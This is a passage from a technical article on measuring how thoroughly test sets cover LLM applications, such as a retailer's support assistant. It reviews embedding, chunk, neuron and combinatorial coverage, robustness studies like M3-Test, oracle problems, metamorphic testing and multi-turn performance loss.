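Weighted: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.73

Basic and weighted coverage always match, because dividing a cluster's total distance by its number of chunks and then weighting by that number restores the total. Broestl and colleagues present weighted coverage as giving more emphasis to clusters with more content, but their formula gives those clusters no more emphasis than basic coverage does. The useful information is in the separate cluster scores. Here, the 0.4 shows that the developers have few questions close to the product safety policies, which isn't visible in the total of 0.73.

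A third version counts a cluster only if at least one question lies within a chosen distance of its centre. If no question were close enough to the product safety cluster, that cluster would contribute 0 instead of 0.04, and the total would drop to 0.69 with all else equal. The result depends on the chosen distance, and Broestl and colleagues report useful distances from 0.15 to 0.8.

A test of the method used a real product's documentation (415 chunks) and 31 questions from the product team. Basic coverage was 69.4%, and four of the five clusters had gaps. After a language model suggested more questions for those clusters, coverage rose to 77.6%.

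In their other test, they combined an investment fund's prospectus with an unrelated document about birds, and used five questions about the fund. The bird cluster still scored 43.2%, so a score of 43% doesn't mean that the questions test 43% of the content. Broestl and colleagues call the score relative, and suggest using it to compare two test sets for the same documents. The comparison has to use the same embedding model for both sets, because some models place related texts closer together than others. They consider a score of 100% undesirable because the questions would simply match the text of the documents.

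The measure shows how close the questions are to the documents, but customers may ask about very different things. Broestl and colleagues criticize other evaluation tools for generating questions from documents instead of from realistic use, yet they propose filling a gap by having a language model suggest questions based on the documents in it. Their outlier filter could make the mismatch with customers' questions worse. A question about price matching might lie far from the retailer's other questions, and the program would then exclude it from the calculation even if hundreds of customers asked it every day, although it would flag the question for a person to review.

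### Chunk Coverage

A question can be close to a chunk in embedding space without the assistant ever retrieving that chunk, because other chunks may be closer. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, count what the application actually retrieves:

Chunk Coverage = different chunks that the test questions retrieve / all chunks in the collection

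They illustrate it with a financial assistant that retrieves three chunks per question. Someone asks by what percentage revenue rose from 2023 to 2024. The assistant retrieves one chunk that gives 2023 revenue as $8 million, one that gives 2024 revenue as $10 million and an irrelevant one about the company's headquarters, and correctly answers 25%. Its faithfulness, the share of its claims that the retrieved text supports, is 1.0. But if the collection has 100 chunks and the assistant retrieves the same three for every test question, the tests cover only 3% of the collection.

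Developers can also use the measure to generate new tests:

1. Run the existing questions and record every chunk that the application retrieves.
2. Stop if coverage has reached the target or the budget has run out.
3. List the chunks that no question has retrieved.
4. Have a language model write one or more questions for each of those chunks.
5. Add the new questions to the test set and go back to step 1.

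None of these steps requires a correct answer, so the retailer could measure Chunk Coverage before anyone had written expected outputs. If its assistant also retrieves three chunks per question, 34 well-chosen questions could in principle cover all 100 chunks. The assistant retrieves 600 chunks for the 200 items in the retailer's dataset, but many are repeats. If only 55 different chunks appear, coverage is 55%.

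Even the 55% may overstate coverage. If "How do I return a damaged item?" retrieves the terms for damaged goods, the gift card policy and the delivery times, all three chunks count as covered, although the question tests only one of them. The developers could also raise coverage without writing any new tests, by having the assistant retrieve ten chunks per question instead of three. Retrieving the right chunk doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, and Kim and colleagues state that the measure doesn't assess correctness. They also state that some chunks, such as standard legal text, may not be worth testing.

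Kim and colleagues tested it on one collection of hospital records and four collections of financial documents. All the available questions together retrieved only 13% to 38% of the chunks, depending on the collection. When the researchers ordered the questions so that each one added new chunks, they reached half of the attainable coverage 1.7 times faster, on average, than in random order. For the hospital records, they needed 248 questions instead of 530 to reach that point, which was still only about 13% of the chunks.

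The hospital collection had no existing questions, so a language model wrote 1,709 using the procedure above. The system retrieved only about 550 of the 2,160 chunks in response to them. Evidently, a system may not retrieve a chunk even when a question has been written about it. If the system failed to retrieve one of the retailer's policies in this way, the developers should check whether the generated questions were poor or whether customers would also have trouble reaching that policy.

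Kim and colleagues also tested whether the guided order exposed faults sooner. They used a standard score called APFD, the average percentage of faults detected, which is higher when faults appear earlier in a test run. With n tests and m faults:

APFD = 1 − (sum of the positions of the first test to reveal each fault) / (n × m) + 1 / (2n)

If ten tests reveal two faults, at tests 1 and 5, the score is 1 − 6/20 + 1/20 = 0.75. Finding the second fault at test 3 instead raises the score to 0.85, although the tests still find two faults.

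The paper reports that guided order improved APFD by 10% to 25% over random order. That range fits the financial collections well but leaves out two results for the hospital records, where APFD rose by 0.7% on one type of failure and fell by 2.9% on another. When a stronger model wrote the hospital questions, guided order did better on every type of failure.

The definition of a fault is a more serious problem. Kim and colleagues treat two failures as the same fault if the overlap between their retrieved chunks, meaning the number of shared chunks divided by the number of distinct chunks across both sets, is above 0.8. Each question retrieves three chunks. If two questions share two of them, the overlap is 2/4 = 0.5, so only identical sets pass the threshold. Each distinct set that leads to a failure therefore counts as a separate fault. An ordering that prioritizes new chunks will find new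 sets early, so the coverage measure and the fault count partly measure the same thing. The paper's check with other thresholds, from 0.6 to 1.0, doesn't address this, since nearly all of the groupings would stay the same.

One bad setting in the retailer's search index could produce 50 failures, each with a different set of chunks. By this definition, these would be 50 faults, although the developers would need to fix only one setting.

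### Neuron coverage and model concepts

Neuron coverage measures activity inside the model rather than in the documents. A neuron is one of the numbers that a neural network calculates between input and output, and its value for a particular input is called its activation.

Neuron coverage = neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one input / all neurons

A retailer that rents its model from another company usually can't see the activations. If it instead runs an open-weight model with 100,000 neurons, and the 200 items activate 97,000 of them, coverage is 97%. This matches the pass rate, but the two figures are unrelated. The developers can't tell what a customer would have to ask to activate the other 3,000 neurons, or whether those neurons matter to a retailer.

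The result also depends on the threshold. In *Antidote or Placebo*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found that their test inputs covered 100% of the neurons in the language model BERT at a threshold of 0.25, but 83% at 0.75. Once coverage reaches 100%, even a useful new test can't raise it.

Ren and colleagues tested whether seven versions of neuron coverage respond to errors. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered sets of the same size. In the noisy set, small changes left the model's classification unchanged. In the erroneous set, similar changes made the model misclassify the text. If neuron coverage were good at detecting failures, the erroneous texts should have raised it much more than the noisy ones.

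The erroneous texts raised coverage only slightly more than the noisy texts did. The paper's headline figure for the difference is 0.32%, one passage gives 0.28%, and the values in its results table average about 0.23 percentage points. In that table, the noisy texts raised coverage by an average of about 4.6 points and the erroneous texts by about 4.8, so nearly all of the increase came from adding new text of any kind.

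Neuron coverage was better at measuring variety. In classification tasks, it correctly ranked test sets by the variety of their texts in 26 of 33 comparisons, and by how evenly they represented categories in 30 of 33. The retailer could measure variety with less computation by comparing the questions themselves.

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide the creation of inputs. Starting from 1,000 texts, a program made random changes such as replacing words with synonyms. The guided versions kept an altered text for further changes if it increased coverage. Each method produced 10,000 texts for classification tasks:

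| Method | Texts that caused an error | Added computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 | — |
| Guided by basic neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Guided by activations outside the usual range | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Guided by activations above the usual maximum | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

The abstract reports a gain of 4.56% from combining all three measures, while the introduction reports 3.35%. The results support the first figure, with a rise of 4.56 percentage points from 15.89% to 20.45%. Basic neuron coverage alone added only 0.15 points.

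A newer approach replaces neurons with units that people can interpret. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into thousands of patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. Another model labels each pattern, for example "Cooking time durations in recipe instructions". The researchers call these patterns concepts and calculate how strongly a test set activates each one compared with the average concept.

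They applied the method to the model Llama 3.1 8B and ten common benchmarks. Together, the benchmarks left 314 concepts essentially inactive, about 1% of the total. These included regulatory compliance and "The assistant explaining why it needs more information", which would matter to a support assistant that has to ask for an order number. Labels like these give developers much better ideas for new tests than a list of inactive neurons.

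The full list of concepts is still a poor denominator for measuring coverage in a particular application. A language model judged between 4.9% and 34.5% of the concepts relevant, depending on the benchmark. The retailer has no reason to cover the concept for discussions of English football, even though it was one of the most active in the benchmarks. A concept that the model lacks can't appear on the list, so the method would miss a gap in the model's knowledge of a new kind of product. Bohacek and colleagues also stress that activating a concept doesn't show that the model can use it correctly.

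### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

Developers want higher coverage because they expect it to expose more failures. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a review of 89 studies, describes this expectation as the field's underlying assumption. It also lists the relationship between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

A fair test of whether higher coverage helps find failures has to compare test sets with the same number of inputs. Adding inputs usually raises coverage and finds more failures, even if coverage itself is no help in finding them. The test should also count distinct failures, since developers learn less from 50 failures with one cause than from five with different causes. The definition of a distinct failure must not depend on the coverage measure.

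Prompt coverage has some of the most encouraging results. Tambon and colleagues found that tests with higher prompt coverage exposed more faults, regardless of the number of tests. Tests guided by prompt coverage found 49% of the faults in one set of programming tasks and 57% in another, compared with 18% and 24% for tests guided by code coverage. However, code coverage is a weak baseline when part of the required program is missing. The faults were also in generated programs, where a test can check the result exactly, which is harder to do with an assistant's answer about returns.

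In the Chunk Coverage experiment, every strategy eventually ran the same questions and found the same faults, so the strategies differed only in the order in which they found them. Finding faults earlier helps a retailer that can run only the first 100 tests, but the benefit will remain uncertain until someone repeats the experiment with faults that people have grouped by cause. There is even less evidence for the embedding measure. Broestl and colleagues show that their method can find thinly tested documents, but they don't compare how many failures different test sets expose.

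Neuron guidance produced more errors from the same number of inputs, but it took longer. At its measured success rate, the random method would need about 12,900 texts to find the 2,045 errors that guidance found, or 2,900 more texts than it made. It could do this in the extra 265 seconds that guidance took if it created and checked about 11 texts a second. For translation and summarization, guidance added more than two hours with all three measures. Ren and colleagues counted every text that caused an error without grouping the texts by cause, so the experiment doesn't show whether guidance found more kinds of error.

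The retailer could run its own comparison between 100 new questions chosen to raise Chunk Coverage and 100 drawn at random from recent requests. Its developers would grade both sets the same way and spend the same amount on each, including the cost of writing questions. Someone who didn't know which set each failure came from would then group the failures by the repair they need.

Suppose the guided questions reveal 12 failures with eight causes, and the random ones reveal six failures with three causes. The guided questions would have found more problems to fix, but those problems might matter less to customers. If the eight causes affect rarely used policies, together they might lead to 40 bad answers a day, while a single cause from the random set could lead to 500. Only the random set gives an estimate of the overall failure rate, so both sets are useful to the retailer.

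### Why a close neighbour can still fail

If "How do I return a damaged item?" passes, a developer still can't assume that every question within a certain embedding distance is safe, because embeddings don't guarantee that the assistant's result stays the same within that distance.

Ren and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. In one example, changing "How" to "Htow" did not affect the model's decision, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reversed it from "not equivalent" to "equivalent". Each change involved a single letter, and a reader would understand both altered versions.

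The distance between two embeddings doesn't show which inputs are close to flipping between a right and a wrong answer. The model that computes the embeddings is usually not the one that writes the assistant's answers, so an embedding contains no record of which questions the assistant gets right.

Embeddings can also place questions with different answers close together. Broestl and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings may handle negation and ambiguity badly. "Can I return a heater I have used?" and "Can I return a heater I haven't used?" share almost all their words, but the retailer's policy may allow only one of the returns.

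The retailer can measure how well the result for one question predicts the result for a similar one. Its developers could take pairs of questions that lie within a chosen distance of each other, run both and count how often the results agree. Suppose that when one question passes, a randomly chosen neighbour also passes 95% of the time. A pass would then be useful evidence about neighbouring questions, but marking them all as safe would miss the failures in about 5% of them.

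## Failures that appear only when conditions combine

The retailer's assistant may correctly answer questions in Polish and questions full of typos, yet fail when a customer writes in Polish with typos. A golden dataset can cover every topic and every policy chunk without containing such a message, because topic coverage and chunk coverage each measure only one property of an input.

### Describing inputs by their features

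To find gaps like this, software testers describe an input by its features. A feature is a property that can take one of several values. The retailer's developers might choose five features with four values each:

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Language | English, Spanish, French, Polish |
| Length | A few words, a sentence, a paragraph, several paragraphs |
| Tone | Neutral, friendly, angry, sarcastic |
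| Topic | Orders, returns, gift cards, product safety |
| Typos | None, one, several, in most words |

Five conditions with four possible values each give 4^5 = 1,024 combinations. Each combination describes a huge number of possible messages, so a developer still has to write or find an actual message and decide what a good answer to it would be.

Suppose the developers start from a neutral English sentence about an order, with no typos, and change one feature at a time. Including the original, that makes 1 + 5 × 3 = 16 tests, or 1.6% of the combinations. In every test, at least four of the five features keep their original values, so no test combines Polish with typos.

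### Covering every pair with 16 tests

Combinatorial testing is a way of trying many combinations with few tests. Its basic measure is t-way coverage, where t is the number of features considered together:

t-way coverage = combinations of t values that appear in at least one test / all possible combinations of t values

Testers leave out combinations that can't occur. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer system with 36 configurations, two of them invalid. Nine tests cover every valid pair of values.

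A covering array is a set of tests with 100% t-way coverage. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from NIST, give a small example with three on–off switches. With three of the retailer's features and two values for each, it looks like this:

| Test | Language | Typos | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | None | Short |
| 2 | English | Many | Long |
| 3 | Polish | None | Long |
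| 4 | Polish | Many | Short |

Any two columns contain all four pairs of values, but only four of the eight possible triples appear. If the assistant failed only on long Polish messages with many typos, all four tests would pass.

The five features in the full example form ten pairs, each with 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, for a total of 160. Each test covers ten of these combinations, so covering all of them takes at least 16 tests, and 16 are enough if the values are arranged suitably. Changing one feature at a time also took 16 tests, but missed all 90 combinations in which both features have unusual values.

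The 16 well-chosen tests still leave most larger combinations untried. They cover 160 of the 640 possible triples of values, or a quarter. Covering every triple would take at least 4^3 = 64 tests, and covering every set of four values would take at least 256.

The number of tests grows quickly with t but slowly with the number of features. For n features with v values each, it is roughly proportional to v^t × log n. The guide includes an array of 13 tests that covers every combination of values for any three of ten on–off settings. Testing every combination of all ten would take 1,024 tests.

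### Why a few features are often enough in ordinary software

Testing only pairs or triples of features makes sense if most failures depend on few features. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, give the example of a microwave oven that fails only when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes. Tests that cover every pair of settings will find that fault.

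The researchers read 329 error reports from a NASA data system and worked out how many conditions each failure required. They also compared the results with earlier studies, including one of recalled medical devices. The table, from the 2010 guide, shows the percentage of failures that required no more than the given number of conditions.

| Conditions | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA system | Network security |
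|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 |
| 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 |
| 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 |
| 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 |
| 5 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule and recommends testing combinations of four to six values for very strong assurance. Testing only pairs of values may miss 10% to 40% or more of the faults, according to the guide.

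The evidence is good but has gaps. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls gave enough detail to count the conditions. The studies also include only failures that somebody noticed, and a failure that needs eight conditions at once might occur too rarely for anyone to report. Still, Qin and colleagues recently compared 295,624 test suites on eight open-source projects and found that coverage of value combinations was a valid predictor of how many faults a suite would detect.

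Kuhn and colleagues suggest that the pattern may exist because programs rarely check many conditions at once. In the software of five aircraft systems, 74% of the 7,685 branching statements involved one variable, and 94% involved at most two.

### Whether the rule carries over to language models

That explanation can't apply to a language model, which has no branches for particular subjects or languages. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also limit their argument to software whose inputs have few distinct values and whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. A customer's free text can take too many values to list, and a conversation is a sequence of events.

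A bigger obstacle is that the same combination of features may cause a failure on one question but not another. The microwave fails every time someone chooses "High" and 20 minutes, so one test of that pair is enough. Suppose the retailer's assistant fails on 10% of Polish messages with several typos. The 16-test array contains that pair once, so it would miss the problem 90% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the developers would need 29 different questions with that pair (0.9^29 ≈ 5%). Running the whole array 29 times with new questions takes 464 tests, which is still manageable.

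Repeated runs of the same question can differ too. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues point out that testing with covering arrays usually relies on the program giving the same output each time. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, on multiple-choice questions with four options. The options can appear in 24 orders, and six of those orders are enough to place any three options in every possible sequence. Across four subjects, the six orders found 78% to 100% of the questions on which at least one reordering changed the model's answer. This usefully reduces the number of orders to test, but they did not compare these six orders with six chosen at random, which might have done nearly as well.

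Two other studies give the rule some support in machine learning. Khadka, Shree and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Degree of Feature Interactions that Determine a Model Prediction*, found that a subset of the features determined most predictions, but they used simple models on three tables of data, such as one on the characteristics of mushrooms. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTIFAI*, measured the accuracy of five small classifiers, four for images and one for pairs of questions, under one or two changes at once, such as blur and extra brightness. They then trained another model to predict accuracy under three or four changes, and its predictions had an aggregate error below 7%.

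But Arif and colleagues predict average accuracy, which can be done without knowing which questions will fail. They also warn that the estimates may be wrong when three or more changes interact in ways that don't appear when only two are combined.

### Testing 400 combinations on every question

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested individual questions under a complete set of combinations of conditions. The models they studied answer questions about images, much as the retailer's assistant would if a customer sent a photo of a broken kettle and asked about a refund.

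They took 1,500 questions from three public datasets and prepared five kinds of image change: blur, noise, compression, brightness and contrast. The five kinds of text change were typos, neighbouring keys, characters that scanning software confuses (such as "3" for "e"), spacing and punctuation, and capital letters. Each kind had four strengths, which produced 20 altered images and 20 altered texts for each question. The tests were:

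- the original image and question
- 40 single changes, with either the image or the text altered
- 400 joint changes, pairing each altered image with each altered text.

Four open-weight models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters answered all 441 versions of every question, producing about 2.6 million answers. An answer passed if it was correct and followed the instruction to be short. Wan and Wang then kept only the questions that a model passed in the original version and with each of the 40 single changes.

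| Model | Questions kept | Failed at least one joint change | Share of joint answers that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 61.4% | 1.05% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 550 | 21.3% | 0.30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 28.7% | 0.51% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 25.8% | 0.42% |

In one case, Qwen2.5-VL gave the correct answer, "Black", when only the image was slightly blurred and when only the text had a few confused characters. With both changes, it answered "Brown". It passed all the individual changes for this question and failed only four of the 400 combinations.

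The last two columns measure different things. If a user sent one of the kept questions to a Qwen model with one randomly chosen joint change, the answer would be unacceptable about once in 200 to 240 attempts. Yet more than a quarter of those questions would fail under at least one combination in the set. Developers need the smaller figure, weighted by how often each combination occurs in traffic, to estimate the failure rate, and the larger one to judge whether 41 passes make a question safe.

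### What the strongest tests miss

Running all 400 combinations is expensive, so a developer might run only the harshest ones. Wan and Wang tested this by taking the strongest version of each image change with the strongest version of each text change, which gives 25 tests. They used two measures to judge the result, where an "affected" question is one that fails at least one of the 400 joint changes:

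Discovery = affected questions that fail at least one selected test / all affected questions

Residual failure = questions that pass every selected test but fail another joint change / all questions that pass every selected test

Qwen2.5-VL failed at least one test on 155 of the 540 questions. The 25 strongest tests exposed 92 of these, a discovery rate of 59%. The model passed all 25 tests on the remaining 448 questions but failed other tests on 63 of them, a residual failure rate of 14.1%. For Qwen3-VL, the discovery rate was 63% and the residual failure rate was 11.4%.

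Running 100 combinations, with the image and text changes always at equal strength, still left residual failure of 8.1% and 7.1%.

The software generated each strength of change separately, so the strongest version of a question may have typos in different words from the version one step down. For Qwen2.5-VL, keeping the image changes at full strength and reducing the text changes by one step exposed failures on more than half of the 63 questions that the strongest tests had missed. The retailer's assistant may therefore handle a badly garbled message in testing and still fail on a slightly garbled one.

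### Failures cluster on certain questions

If each of the 400 joint tests per question had the same independent 0.5% chance of failing, 87% of questions would fail at least once (1 − 0.995^400). The Qwen models failed on only 26% to 29% of questions, so their failures must cluster on certain ones. Qwen2.5-VL's 1,111 failures fell on 155 questions, an average of about seven each.

Wan and Wang make a similar comparison with the number of affected questions held fixed. If Qwen2.5-VL's failures were independent and still affected 28.7% of the questions, only 4.6% of all questions would fail two or more joint tests, but 21.9% did.

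The models therefore passed most of the kept questions under every combination but failed a minority under several, so combinations alone don't explain the failures. Blur with neighbouring-key typos was the most harmful pairing for both Qwen models, but it caused failures in only 4.0% and 2.4% of cases where the model had passed both changes separately.

### Repeat runs and regrading

To check for random variation, Wan and Wang reran every joint failure of the two Qwen models, along with an equal number of joint tests that the models had passed on the same questions. They sent the requests one at a time instead of in batches of four or six, a change that can alter a model's output. Even so, about 90% of the failures happened again, while only 0.3% of the passes for one model and 0.6% for the other turned into failures.

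A stricter count includes a question only if the joint failure recurs in a rerun while the original question and both single changes still pass. Of the affected questions, 148 of 155 for Qwen2.5-VL and 157 of 170 for Qwen3-VL met this standard. Using it would lower the affected shares only to about 27% and 24%. However, the reruns left out questions that had passed all 400 joint tests. Some of those might fail on a second attempt, so the true shares could also be higher.

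Grading errors are harder to rule out. When an answer didn't exactly match a stored one, a small Qwen model graded it as a pass or a fail. Wan and Wang reviewed 71 failures from questions that had failed only one joint test, because a single grading mistake could have put those questions on the list. They judged 57 of the failures valid. If the same proportion holds for all such questions, correcting the list would lower the affected shares by a little over one percentage point.

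That review left out questions with several failures. A judge that wrongly rejects a synonym could do so under every combination that produces the synonym, making one grading mistake look like a cluster of failures. The results still hold when the grader scores only meaning, not length or format, with residual failure between 11.4% and 15.4% for the Qwen models.

The text changes seem fair. Two people checked 300 altered questions and found that all kept their meaning. The software never edited numbers, negations or words shorter than four letters.

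### Which 25 combinations to test

Wan and Wang compared several ways of choosing 25 joint tests for each question. The table shows discovery, the share of affected questions that each method found.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array for pairs, average of 64 arrays | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from the other three models | 80% | 80% |

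Strongest-first does slightly better here than the fixed set of 25 did because this comparison skips duplicates. When a text change leaves a short question unchanged, the method moves on to the next combination instead of testing an identical input.

The covering arrays beat random choice, but even the best of the 64 lost to strongest-first. The way the inputs are described helps explain this. Each input has four features: the kind and strength of its image change, and the kind and strength of its text change. An array of 25 tests can cover all 121 pairs of values, but a failure that needs slight blur together with a particular strength of character confusion depends on all four values at once. A 25-test array has only about a 1 in 16 chance of containing any given combination of four.

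The developers could instead treat the whole altered image as one feature and the whole altered text as another, each with 20 values. The same failure would then involve only two features, but covering every pair of values would take all 400 tests. Whether an application follows the rule that few features cause most failures can therefore depend on how the developers define the features.

Wan and Wang built the learned order by counting how often each of the 400 combinations had made the other three models fail on a separate set of images, then running those that caused the most failures first. With ten tests, this order found about 70% of the affected questions, compared with about 30% for strongest-first. Collecting the other models' results from scratch would take 327,000 to 420,000 requests, so the method makes sense mainly for a company that already has results from earlier models.

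### How far the M3-Test results extend

The four models are small and open-weight, and a larger commercial model might fail less often. The word-level changes in Brittlebench lowered the accuracy of large and small models by similar amounts, so size alone may not solve the problem. Still, these results don't show how often a commercial model would fail.

The affected share also depends on how many combinations the researchers try. Combining only three kinds of image change with three kinds of text change affected an average of 16% and 15% of the Qwen questions, compared with 29% and 26% for the full set. Adding more kinds of change could raise those shares but not lower them, so they aren't fixed properties of the models.

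Finally, a program made all the changes, and the study counted every combination equally. Real photos and messages have their own mix of faults, and customers probably send some combinations often, such as a dark, blurred photo with a hurried message. The retailer could label a random sample of real requests by feature, find the most common combinations, and test several questions for each. Many of the 1,024 combinations would remain untested, but customers would seldom send those.

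## What a stored input and answer leave out

Once the retailer's developers notice that no item combines Polish with typos, they can write one. Other gaps are harder to close because they come from the format of a golden dataset. Each item needs an approved output, so questions with no clear answer are hard to include. Items often contain a single message, so they miss cases where customers refer back to what they wrote five minutes ago. Items also stay the same until someone edits them, so they may not reflect the retailer's current policies.

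### Requests without an easy right answer

A tester needs some way of telling whether an output is correct. Software engineers call this a test oracle, and the lack of a cheap, reliable one is the oracle problem. A pocket calculator is an oracle for a function that adds two numbers. In a golden dataset, the oracle is the approved output together with the grader, so developers tend to write items for questions whose answers they can look up. These requests take more work:

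- **Ambiguous:** "Can I send it back?" from a customer with three recent orders.
- **Unanswerable:** "Do you match other shops' prices?" when no policy mentions price matching.
- **Open-ended:** "Which kettle would suit my mother? Her hands shake."

A golden dataset can store an approved description of a good reply, which might require the assistant to ask which order the customer means or to admit that it doesn't know. But the developers first have to agree on what a good reply is, and even specialists can find that hard. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) describes an earlier study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly because they gave different weight to safety, engagement and cultural context.

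Public benchmarks also tend to use requests that are easy to grade. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests of language models use complete requests, although incomplete ones are common in chat logs.

Random sampling doesn't solve the problem if the developers then discard the requests they can't agree on. Suppose they draw 200 requests, discard 30 and find five failures among the 170 they keep. The failure rate for those 170 is 2.9%. For all 200, it could be from 2.5%, if every discarded request would have received a good answer, to 17.5%, if none would.

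Even when a task has a stored outcome, people may disagree with the result of checking against it. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in τ-bench, a benchmark of 165 airline and retail tasks. After each conversation, a program compares the company's database with a stored final state. The participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some tasks have several valid solutions, and a pass-or-fail check can't distinguish a completed task from a correct refusal. The participants may also have been wrong in some cases, since a customer can't see whether a refund went to the right card.

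### Comparing outputs with each other

A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. It lets testers find some errors without knowing the right answer. For example, sin(x) always equals sin(π − x), so a tester can run a sine program on both 1.3 and π − 1.3 and report a fault if the results differ by more than a rounding error.

For the retailer, changing the customer's name must not change the refund period:

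Refund period (question, name A) = refund period (question, name B)

The developers could test this as follows:

1. Take a logged question about returns and sign it "Anna Kowalska".
2. Run it and extract the number of days from the answer.
3. Sign the same question "James Miller" and run it again.
4. Report a fault if the two numbers differ.

If 30 of 1,000 pairs disagree, the assistant has given at least 30 wrong answers, although the developers don't know which answer in each pair is wrong. They would have to run each version several times to find out whether the name caused the difference or the answer varies even when the name stays the same. The same method works for open-ended requests. Nobody can say which kettle is the right recommendation, but the assistant shouldn't suggest more expensive kettles to James than to Anna.

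Suppose the policy allows 30 days but the assistant tells everyone 14. Every pair of answers agrees, so the test misses the error. A second relation could require that if a return is too late on day 20, it is also too late on day 25, but an assistant that consistently applies a 14-day limit passes that too. Only a comparison with the policy reveals the error, and that comparison needs an oracle.

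Ma and colleagues list other replacements for an exact match, including scoring how similar two texts are and having AI agents choose the best of several answers. The same error could get past both. "You have 14 days" and "You have 30 days" are almost identical texts, and choosing among several answers doesn't help if they all give the wrong period.

### Standards that shift during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine people who build products with language models volunteered to try a tool called EvalGen. A language model was asked to find up to three well-known people or things in a tweet and write a sentence about each. Participants chose criteria and graded outputs with a thumbs up or down, and EvalGen selected automatic checks that matched their grades.

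Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first rejected any output that listed something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns. One participant gave some outputs a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades. Two others disagreed about the hashtag "#Nike". One wanted Nike left out, while the other wanted it listed without the symbol. EvalGen gave both a check that only looked for the symbol, which matched the second person's grades but not the first's.

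The paper calls this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also need to grade outputs to work out their criteria. The evidence is limited to nine volunteers, most of whom worked on somebody else's task, for up to 40 minutes. Developers who know their own product might settle on criteria sooner. The researchers doubt that more time would end the drift, because participants adapted their criteria to the model's outputs, and a new model will produce different ones.

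An approved answer that the retailer's developers wrote before launch reflects their concerns at the time. Suppose that in March they pass any reply with the right return terms. By June, they have read hundreds of replies and also require the deadline to appear in the first two sentences. If the score falls from 97% to 91% over those months, the assistant may have become worse, or the drop may be due to the stricter standard. The developers can check which by regrading the saved March outputs against the June standard.

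### One request spread over several messages

In a real conversation, the assistant's input includes everything that came before the latest message. Some faults appear only with a particular history. For example, a bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, affected only stale sessions.

Laban and colleagues measured what happens when a user gives the details of a task gradually. They took 600 tasks of six kinds: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving arithmetic problems, describing tables and summarizing documents. They split each task into pieces. The first piece gives the general aim, such as "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?", and each of the others adds one detail, such as how many snowballs he can make in an hour. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. Fifteen models attempted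 each task ten times in each of three forms:

| What the model received | Average score, relative to the original task |
|---|---|
| The original task in one message | 100% |
| All the pieces as a list in one message | 95% |
| The pieces spread over several messages | 61% |

Rewording the tasks as lists lowered performance only slightly, so most of the 39% loss came from spreading the information over several messages. GPT-4.1 wrote a correct database query for 93.0% of the original tasks, 86.5% of the lists and 46.0% of the conversations. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting a task over just two messages lowered performance.

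Laban and colleagues found that models often guessed missing details, gave a full answer too early, and kept building on it after the user had supplied the real details. Results also varied more between runs of the same task. The gap between a model's 90th and 10th percentile scores more than doubled, to about 50 points. The retailer would therefore learn little from running a multi-turn item once.

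The simulated users were unusually slow to provide information. In other ways they were easier to deal with than real users, because they stayed on topic and always had the necessary details. A conversation also counted as a success as soon as any answer was right, so the models had several chances.

### The loss in newer models

The effect is still present in 2026 models, but its size varies a lot. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, using five models and the same six kinds of task. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, the older GPT-4o lost 19.3 and the small open-weight model Qwen3-14B lost 22.4.

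Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested systems that retrieve documents, as the retailer's assistant does. They ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models, based on 750 questions that require several facts. Compared with asking the whole question at once, answer quality fell by an average of 11.7% when the software searched with all of the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it searched with only the latest message. A customer's latest message might be "the blue one", which would retrieve nothing useful about returns.

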